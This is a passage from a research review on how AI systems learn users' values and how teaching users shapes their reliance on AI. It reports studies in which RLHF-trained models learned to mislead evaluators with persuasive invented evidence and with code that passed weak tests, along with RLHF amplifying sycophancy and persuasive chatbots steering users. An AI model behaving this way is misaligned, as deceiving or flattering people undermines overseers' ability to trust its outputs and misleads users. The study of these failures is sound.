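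Simulated users know too much, which is their most serious weakness for research on user education. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) describes their knowledge as "superhuman" and notes that they struggle to stay within limits set by a prompt. Researchers cannot test a lesson about how AI systems fail on a simulated user that already knows how they fail. A simulated user that is supposed to hold a false belief, like the user who thought the plan saved no time, may also act on the truth anyway.

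Simulating how people change their minds is also difficult. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with matched human participants. The models' updates were statistically indistinguishable from people's only when the models started from realistic opinions, and they became less accurate as the starting opinions moved further from human ones. To simulate a course on AI, researchers would therefore have to ask real people what they believe before taking it.

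Newer simulators address some of these problems. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user to show 13 behaviours seen in real conversations, including keeping some criteria hidden, gradually changing requirements, and failing to answer a clarifying question. These behaviours make value learning harder in realistic ways. Testing user education instead requires a simulated user with a specific misconception that only a good explanation corrects. Researchers have already fine-tuned language models to make the algebra mistakes typical of secondary-school students. A similar model of misconceptions about AI agents would have to be based on observations of the people who use them.

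## Experiments in which the system learns what users want

Experiments with real people can test value learning by itself. Participants in the studies below used systems that adapted to them but received no training in how those systems worked or where they failed, so any benefit came from the system's adaptation. A system may predict a user's choices accurately, leave the user satisfied, or serve the user's later interests, and success at one does not guarantee the others. Most of these studies measured satisfaction, a few measured accuracy, and none checked whether users were better off weeks later.

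### Ratings and comparisons

Most value learning starts with people choosing between outputs. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected such choices for InstructGPT, the 2022 model behind the original ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, which would take much longer to collect one pair at a time.

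A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It usually assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Developers fit the scores to people's actual choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model. It adjusts the language model itself so that preferred responses become more likely than they were originally, and rejected ones less likely.

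Both methods normally pool everyone's choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a separate value model for each person does better. They represented each user by a short string of learned numbers, which the language model receives before the user's message. Training adjusts the numbers to fit that user's past ratings. Each string is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the method can learn about one person partly from others with similar tastes.

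Two years after rating AI responses in 2023, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four unlabelled models side by side. All four were versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. One was the generic version, and one had a description of the user in its prompt. The other two were trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other on those ratings plus the user descriptions.

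| Model | Share of first responses chosen as best | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on pooled ratings with personal strings | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings, and the personal value model added only about 1.5 points. Describing the user in the prompt lowered the ratings, largely because the models then wrote shorter replies.

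The study measured immediate preference in open-ended conversation, where people may want similar things from a chatbot. Individual differences probably matter more when an agent acts for someone. Muse could not have learned from pooled ratings whether Robb wanted to approve each buyer.

A preference for personalized replies is also weak evidence of value learning unless the system personalized them for the person judging them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that participants preferred a personalized assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. The assistant had tailored those responses to invented characters whom the participants knew nothing about. Participants may simply have found the responses more specific or better written.

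### Questions the system asks

People often struggle to describe their preferences in full, so a system can ask about them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this generative active task elicitation and tried it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the conversation so far.
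2. It wrote an informative question that was easy to answer. Depending on the version, this was an open question, a yes-or-no question or an example to judge.
3. The user answered, and the exchange continued for five minutes.
4. GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that the user would say yes to each of a set of new cases.

The transcript was therefore the value model. Li and colleagues recruited 388 people for three tasks: choosing articles to read, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions, and others wrote their own descriptions of what they wanted or, in the article task, labelled examples.

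The main measure was accuracy, meaning the probability GPT-4 gave to the answers people chose. Questions beat written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when speed also counted. The advantages over other methods were statistically significant only in the article and email tasks. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and sometimes less.

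One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A system that took the written rule literally would have misjudged what this person wanted, and a concrete example corrected the rule. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Users may therefore learn what they want as the system learns it, although in this study people who had answered questions and people who had only written a description judged the new cases similarly.

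### Rewards for a whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put the idea of rewarding a whole interaction into practice by scoring each response on what it led to. For every candidate response, a language model playing the user continued the conversation for a few turns. The training program then scored the whole conversation:

score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

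Task success was measured by comparing the final product with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The length penalty grew with the amount of text, up to a limit, and another language model rated interactivity. A candidate's reward was its average score over the simulated continuations, and training made high-reward candidates more likely.

In one example, the simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumed it should also convert everything to lower case and remove common words, and its final program was wrong. The trained model first asked about the user's preferred word-splitting tool, error handling and installing the necessary software, then wrote a program that passed every test.

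Wu and colleagues tested the method with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained model. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Participants also rated their own documents, but no independent reader judged them.

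The training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 28% of clear cases, up from 10% before training, and in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%.

Using the same study design, Suh and colleagues found that the method's success also depends on the simulated user. Simulators are particularly poor at representing individuals. Kirk and colleagues built a simulated twin of each participant and had it rank the four models. When results were pooled across participants, the twins that held their own conversations ranked the models in the right order. But they picked their participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

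### Planning for a goal the system cannot see

In an assistance game, the system's reward depends on the person's actual goal, whether or not the person approves of each action. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each incorrect block.

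The assistant's value model is a neural network's prediction of which block belongs at each location. The network also predicts what the player will do next. Before acting, the assistant uses both predictions to simulate many sequences of moves, then chooses the action that should bring the pair closest to finishing the house. During training, the program compares the predictions with the real blueprint and corrects them. A standard learning algorithm that had to work out the goal and the right actions together, without separate predictions, barely helped.

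In the user study, 16 people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, with no assistant, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

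Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this kind of training removes the incentive to deceive, since an assistant that convinces the player a wrong wall is right still loses points. They propose extending the method to language models by giving a simulated user a written task and having another model judge whether the assistant completed it. A coding assistant could face tests the simulated user cannot see, so it would have a reason to fix bugs the user would miss.

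This works only if the training program knows the true goal. The Minecraft players also had a complete blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and could see every mistake. Someone using an agent to sell a keyboard has no such blueprint for how it should handle strangers.

### Stored memories

Assistants can also build a model of a user's values from earlier conversations. In one common method, a language model summarizes what the user revealed and adds the summary to the assistant's instructions for the next session.

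*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a trial with preregistered main analyses. The analysis included 992 people, who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot had summaries of each person's previous sessions. In another, it had a summary of a long questionnaire each person had filled in beforehand, and in a third it had no personal information.

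Participants noticed the personalization, but it did not make them find the chatbot more useful or competent, or feel closer to it. All three ratings rose during the week in every group. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. At that point the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, so its knowledge of the users cannot explain the difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalize may have caused it.

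They also tested overreliance by having the AI suggest new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither personalized group accepted more impossible suggestions than the third group. The memory group did accept slightly more of the plausible ones, though this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The groups did not differ in how much participants regretted sharing information or their decisions during the study, which was the closest any of these experiments came to measuring later interests.

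Another exploratory result suggests that memory can make users' mental models less accurate. Personal details in people's messages increased faster in the memory group, but these participants did not report disclosing more than the others. The system may therefore have been learning more about them than they realized. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues in which most users of ChatGPT's memory feature were surprised by what it had kept.

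Longer studies may still measure only satisfaction. *MemUse* (2026) had 40 people write to an AI diary companion between November 2025 and February 2026, and randomly assigned each session one of seven memory settings. Participants rated each session from 1 to 7. Such ratings can show which kind of memory people like, but not whether they would later endorse its influence on them.

### When users approve of errors they cannot see

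A system trained on approval learns to produce whatever people approve of, including errors they don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs.

For the story task, the researchers trained the model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. This rule imitated human approval, since their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three easy tests.

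Then 35 people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. Evaluators became much worse at catching errors:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
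|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not making less effort. The model's wrong answers about the stories came with more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote.

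*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with the training. The program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. The language model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not recognize it, so making arguments more plausible was the main way to earn a higher reward.

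They repeated the story-task training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with chance at 50%. When they kept the other changes but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other details of the training.

 

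Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, where the cuts affected only about 30% of the problem descriptions. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that they hid the stories from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long articles either.

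The critique accepts that the evaluators made mistakes but explains them differently. In the story task, approval from a judge produced better answers when the judge could see the facts and persuasive errors when it could not. Lang and colleagues' analysis of raters who see only part of what happened supports the same explanation. The danger therefore depends on how often the people giving feedback lack the facts. Hired raters can have time and reference material, but ordinary users often ask a question because they do not know the answer.

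### How agreement turns into sycophancy

Sycophancy is one case of a system learning the wrong thing from approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it back to the comparison data. If raters tend to favour responses that endorse the user's view, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training then makes the language model agree more often.

RLHF can amplify a slight bias. It usually penalizes a model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. With ideal training, the probability of each response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score.

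Suppose a user states something false, and 55% of the time raters choose a response that agrees over one that disagrees. By the formula for comparisons, agreement adds about 0.2 to the score. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with the false statement 20% of the time before training would do so 65% of the time afterward. But if raters noticed the error a little more often, and chose the agreeing response only 45% of the time, the same training would reduce the original 20% to about 3%. Real training doesn't follow the formula this exactly, but small differences in what raters notice can have large effects.

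Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score their four models' responses from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. The two models with extra training scored 0.5 points higher than the other two. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a preference rating 2.25 points higher on the 100-point scale, after accounting for length and three other traits.

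Multiplying the two figures suggests that sycophancy explains about one point of the roughly seven-point gap in ratings between the trained models and the others. More specific content explains about twice as much. People rewarded sycophancy, but it was not the main reason they preferred the trained models. These are correlations in small models, and the study did not test whether the sycophancy misled anyone. Sycophancy has also appeared in larger products, notably in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

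### Could better feedback make user education unnecessary?

The results partly support the objection that all these failures come from poor training signals, which developers can improve without teaching users anything. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of imitated approval, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The corrected story experiment and AssistanceZero also show the value of basing rewards on the facts.

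Such signals are easiest to obtain when someone can check the result, as with a program or an exam question, and harder when the right action depends on one user's wishes. Even with better signals, the corrected story model was wrong 28% of the time, and a user who had not read the story would need some other way to tell which answers to reject. Whether that makes user education necessary depends on how many errors are acceptable and what other safeguards exist.

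Developers can also help raters find errors. Shi describes DxHF, an interface that splits two responses into individual claims and links the corresponding ones so that raters can compare the responses point by point. Even modest help could matter, because moving raters from 55% to 45% in the calculation above was enough to reverse the effect of training. But the interface shows only where the responses differ, so raters still have to know which claim is true. When the rater is also the user, this help also educates them by giving them a more accurate picture of what the system has produced.

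A third option is to train systems on stated principles. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions work better than preferences, and that "no amount of preference data" can eliminate sycophancy because comparisons always lose part of what people value. That conclusion is too strong if raters can recognize the errors a sycophantic system endorses, because their comparisons would then penalize endorsing those errors. Prohibitions face a similar difficulty because a rule against endorsing false statements works only if something in the training process can identify them.

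Rules are more promising when violations are easy to detect, as with a rule against sending a home address without asking. Robb would have needed some understanding of Muse to think of that rule himself, but Meta could have made it the default. Such defaults cover the risks that developers foresee and most users share. For anything more personal, the system still depends on what users think to tell it. Users can forget things even in tasks far simpler than running an agent, as the participant who forgot about .edu addresses did.

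## Experiments in which users are taught how the system works

To test user education by itself, researchers change what people know and leave the system alone. Their lessons take five main forms:

1. General AI literacy lessons cover AI systems as a whole, not one product.
2. Descriptions of one system tell people what a particular product does or how it works.
3. Onboarding gives people examples of where that system succeeds and fails before they start using it.
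4. Explanations at the moment of decision come with each output, and may give reasons, sources or a level of confidence.
5. Practice with feedback lets people make a judgement and then see the right answer, or the system's answer.

A quiz can show whether a lesson improved someone's mental model of the system, but appropriate reliance has to be measured from behaviour, using two numbers. C is the share of the system's correct outputs that people accept, and W, the rate of overreliance, is the share of its wrong outputs that they accept. A lesson that only makes people warier lowers both, while one that helps them tell correct outputs from wrong ones increases C − W, which is 0 for someone who accepts outputs at random and 1 for someone who accepts all the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones.

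### General lessons about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT predicts text, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, while the other only introduced it. The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT that they could accept or set aside to find the answer themselves. Four of the eight recommendations were wrong.

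Students who read the full explanation accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also accepted fewer of the correct ones, 63% compared with 81%, and that difference was statistically significant. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong recommendations was therefore about 14 points for students who read the full explanation and 25 for the other group. These are rough figures from a small sample, but they suggest that the students became more suspicious without becoming more discerning. The explanation took about four minutes to read, and its readers did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group did.

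Urging people to be sceptical has had a similar result. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse as the experiment went on. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318, calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

Research on simpler prediction models had been more encouraging. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied lessons of this kind in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. According to Puppart and Aru's summary of related work from 2021, they found that overreliance fell significantly when people read a short warning that a model becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data. This warning may have worked better than a general call for caution because it told people when to doubt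 the model.

In a randomized trial, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australians without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*). Both lessons reduced people's intention to ask higher-risk questions but did not change their intention to ask lower-risk ones. The trial measured intentions, though, and people may behave differently when they are worried about a symptom.

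*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

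Students from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the control group, and 74% of the good ones, compared with 79%. The gap between good and poor prompts accepted was 23 points with the workshop and 12 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. When they accepted a poor prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the 76 students who attended may have differed from the 40 who did not.

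People also need to know when a chatbot is trying to influence them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants played the part of a language model for about 15 minutes, predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing responses that a reward model would score highly. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a charity donation, another asked for money without giving a proper cause, and the third steered them towards a "featured" hotel.

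The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 37%. Persuasion fell for both the charity appeal and the attempted scam, so people may have become harder to persuade in general. No real money changed hands, although the researchers asked participants to act as if it did.

Teaching users can also improve a chatbot's answers, because those answers depend on what users type. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people solved ranking problems about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in how to write prompts. For some of them, the training focused on sycophancy. The training made the assistant less likely to copy a person's wrong ranking, and its advice improved. But errors from the conversation still spread into the advice, and the paper concludes that literacy "alone may be insufficient"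 and that the systems have to change too. The need for systems to change is half of the bidirectional claim, though a better lesson might have done more.

### Describing how one system works

General lessons cannot teach users much about a specific product. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing how one writing assistant works helps people catch its mistakes. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever writers pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers used a language model to insert a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. They chose these kinds of mistakes because they are easy to recognize and fix.

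Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also covered how the assistant works. The longer video explained that a language model writes suggestions from the text so far, that the program filters them before showing any, and that writers can steer them by typing into an instruction box.

The table gives the results for the second group compared with the first. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two videos had the same effect.

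| Measure | Group that learned how the assistant works | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about its inner workings | More correct answers | p < 0.01 |
| Ease of use | Higher ratings | p < 0.05, but above the 0.01 threshold set to allow for five such tests |
| Errors per word in the finished letter | More | p < 0.05, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations |
| Flawed suggestions accepted, per word | More | p < 0.05, exploratory |
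| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | Higher | p = 0.084, exploratory |
| Relevance, flow and tone of the letter | Similar | p = 0.40, 0.87 and 0.95 |

The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions. The group that understood the system better therefore behaved mostly the same as the other group, and its letters clearly differed in only one respect, in which they were worse.

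That difference needs replication. Rismani and colleagues had predicted fewer errors and used a one-sided test, which is appropriate only for a result in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.025, which is significant alone but would not be significant after correcting for the study's 11 hypotheses. Sixteen of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but the check they describe did not cover errors in the finished letters.

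In the eight-person pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% for the others. The researchers used this difference to decide how many people to recruit for the main experiment, but there the difference leaned in the opposite direction. So the explanation probably did not make people much better at catching mistakes, and it is uncertain whether it made them worse.

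Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. Another possible reason is that the video did not cover where the assistant makes mistakes, and hearing that the program filters its suggestions could reasonably lead someone to expect few errors. People who saw the video did rate the suggestions as having slightly fewer errors, although this difference was not significant.

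Descriptions of a system can also cover its values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants relied less on an AI when presented with values it might have. Lower reliance is not necessarily an improvement, since a writer may lose useful suggestions along with unwanted ones.

### Showing people where a system fails

Instead of explaining how a system works, a lesson can describe when it is reliable. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed giving users this information directly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for what to teach. Their method has four steps:

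1. Researchers record how people perform alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people's usual choice leads to mistakes.
3. A language model describes each group in words, and the program refines the description with examples from inside and outside the group.
4. New users learn these rules, each of which advises them to use or ignore the AI in a certain kind of case.

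The algorithm scores each group of cases by the gain from following its rule:

G = Σ (loss from people's usual choice − loss from following the rule)

The sum runs over the cases in the group. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, G is the number of mistakes that the rule would prevent. The method therefore leaves out facts about the AI, such as a weakness people already allow for, that would not change what people do.

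In the first experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. Alone, they were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI was right 79.0% of the time. People using the AI without onboarding did no better, at 77.2%. New participants who received onboarding reached 82.6%, a significant improvement, and used the AI's answer in 26% of cases, compared with 17% without onboarding. Participants whose onboarding was built with an older method reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no onboarding.

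Everyone in these comparisons had already seen a card of facts about the AI's accuracy, so the gain came from the rules and examples. Some facts on such a card are hard to use, because a warning about failure helps only if users can recognize the situation before they know the answer. For example, the AI was right in 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights, but someone who knows that a photograph contains a traffic light has already solved the problem.

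The second experiment used multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Participants scored 52.8% alone, 75.0% with the AI and 74.4% with the AI after onboarding. The AI alone scored 72.9%. Mozannar and colleagues think onboarding made no difference here partly because the AI was much more accurate than people working alone. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included statements of uncertainty, so participants may already have known when to be careful.

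They also tried showing advice beside each case on whether to use or ignore the AI, but this did not replace teaching people when to do each. With both onboarding and the advice, people scored 79.9% on the traffic lights, less than with onboarding alone. On the questions, the advice without onboarding lowered the score to 69.8%, although that drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

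### Explanations alongside each output

*Framing an AI with Values* cites several studies in which explanations alone did not reduce overreliance, although they seem the most convenient kind of lesson because they arrive when a user needs them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

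One likely reason is that a source lets people check an answer against something outside the system. An explanation comes from the same system that made the mistake, and can make the mistake more convincing. Similarly, evaluators in Wen's experiment accepted more wrong answers when a model's arguments for them were more coherent. Rismani and colleagues cite Gagan Bansal and others, who argue that explanations should inform people rather than persuade them.

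Expressions of doubt may help more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases can help people judge when to rely on the system only if it uses them more often when it is wrong. A system that hedged every answer would encourage people to ignore the hedging or doubt all of them.

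### Practice with an AI's probabilities

People deciding whether to follow advice also need to know how likely they are to be right without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered experiment published in November 2026, tested whether people can learn this by watching an AI express uncertainty. Someone is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Novices tend to give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

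The experiment had 300 novices look at images of white blood cells and estimate the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test with neither. Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, but the experiment displayed them in three ways, each to 100 people:

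- The original probabilities were cautious, often expressing less certainty than the AI's accuracy justified.
- The recalibrated probabilities matched its accuracy. For more than 80% of cells they were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The categorical display said only "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers divided each person's estimates into five ranges and calculated

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / n) × (pₖ − fₖ)²

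where n is the total number of estimates, nₖ is the number in range k, pₖ is their average, and fₖ is the share of those cells that really were blasts. Perfect calibration gives 0. With the original display, the average error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Taking square roots, the typical mismatch between stated and actual frequencies shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The other two displays brought no clear improvement.

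People learned more about their own judgement from the display that described the AI less accurately. They had been too certain, and the cautious AI gave them an example of moderation. They learned to give fewer extreme probabilities in general, but got no better than the other groups at telling which cells were difficult. The share of cells that people classified correctly rose by about three percentage points with all three displays.

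A display that understates the AI's certainty may make users more modest but give them a worse mental model of the AI. The paper rejects secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty and proposes keeping the accurate probability available and openly labelling any teaching signal. The experiment does not show how either display would affect reliance, because users were tested without AI advice and in the same session.

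Using an AI repeatedly differs from practising with feedback, because the AI can correct particular mistakes without teaching people to find new ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people talked with a chatbot over four weeks and judged, before, during and after these conversations, whether items were false. They were more accurate while the chatbot helped them, but their unaided accuracy on new items declined.

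### How updates make knowledge out of date

Even a successful lesson can become outdated when the system changes. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make people perform worse with it, because their mental model of when to trust it is no longer correct.

For example, suppose half of a user's documents are invoices and half are contracts, and she gets 90% of each kind right on her own. Her assistant is better than she is at invoices and worse at contracts, so she has learned to accept its work on invoices and do the contracts herself. An update then makes the assistant worse than she is at invoices and better at contracts.

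| | Assistant on invoices | Assistant on contracts | Assistant alone, overall | User and assistant together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| New version, old habits | 80% | 97% | 88.5% | 85% |
| New version, new habits | 80% | 97% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

The assistant improves by 11 points, but the pair does 7.5 points worse until the user learns to do the opposite of what she did before. Her understanding of the old version causes the loss. A user who had never learned to rely on the assistant for invoices and did everything herself would have stayed at 90%.

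Developers can avoid the loss by preserving what users already rely on. If an update kept the assistant's accuracy at 95% on invoices and raised it to 80% on contracts, its overall accuracy would be 87.5%, slightly below the other new version, but the user's old habits would still produce 92.5% accuracy. Simple error patterns also help, since they should be easier to relearn. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* cites research showing that people work best with systems whose errors are simple and predictable.

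System updates create a trade-off between general and specific lessons. A general warning such as "Language models can sound confident and be wrong" stays useful across many versions but rarely helps users decide which answer to reject. A rule about one system's mistakes can help them decide, but it may become harmful after the next release. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend revising users' mental models continually, with short explanations tied to particular outputs and regular prompts to reflect, instead of giving a single lesson at the start. Automatic methods like the one Mozannar's team built could help keep lessons current, but each new version would need fresh data on where it fails and when people use it.

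### Why understanding and reliance come apart

General lessons and descriptions of how a system works have the clearest effects on understanding. The best evidence that training improves how people rely on a system comes from onboarding that shows them where it fails, though this onboarding worked on only one of two tasks. Specific warnings and sources also look promising, but explanations often make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

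Part of the difference lies in what people learn. A user can identify a language model's wrong sentences from knowing where it fails, but not from knowing that it predicts the next word. In an earlier study by Mozannar and others, only half the participants could accurately describe the cases their onboarding covered, and those who could performed significantly better. Understanding the system's failures was thus associated with better reliance on it.

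Researchers also often measure understanding by asking people how much they know. Among the French students, questionnaire scores on generative AI had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.01). Fan and colleagues' tutorial raised self-rated literacy and reduced persuasion, but people with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade, so the scores could not explain the effect. Feeling knowledgeable may even be a disadvantage. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which more AI-literate people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did, though the study did not test whether literacy was the cause.

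Overconfidence matters because, if no other help is available, people should follow the system when it is more likely to be right than they are. A user who is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time will wrongly override an assistant that is right 80% of the time, even if they know its accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) therefore proposed correcting people's confidence in themselves, instead of only teaching them about the AI's uncertainty, error patterns or reasons.

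Finally, people may know that an output could be wrong and decide that checking is not worth the effort. Checking pays only if

q × d × L > k

where q is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking will reveal and fix the error, L is the harm the error would cause, and k is the cost of checking. Most of the cover-letter writers noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, but L was small because no employer would read the letters. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that leaving some mistakes in may have been a sensible way to save time.

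When an agent shares its user's address, L is much larger, but d may be 0 if the message goes out before the user can see it. Teaching users can then help only beforehand, by leading them to withhold the address or limit what the agent can do.

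## Experiments that measure both directions together

Teaching users can improve both their understanding and the system's, because better-informed users give more informative feedback. A few experiments have tested this by measuring both what people understood and what the system learned. Most assigned participants their goals, because researchers can check a system's estimate of someone's values only if they already know those values.

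### Explanations and the quality of feedback

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help robots learn what their commander wants. The experiment used the Scout Exploration Game, in which a person commands three robot scouts that have to cross an unknown map of 400 squares, some of which hold bombs. The scouts could pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Each participant received weights for these goals that added up to 100%, and the scouts could not see them.

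In each round, every scout proposed a route and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts began with equal weights on all four goals and revised them after each set of answers. If the participant accepted a route, the scout followed it as far as the map allowed. If the participant rejected it, the scout used the revised weights to choose a new route without asking for approval.

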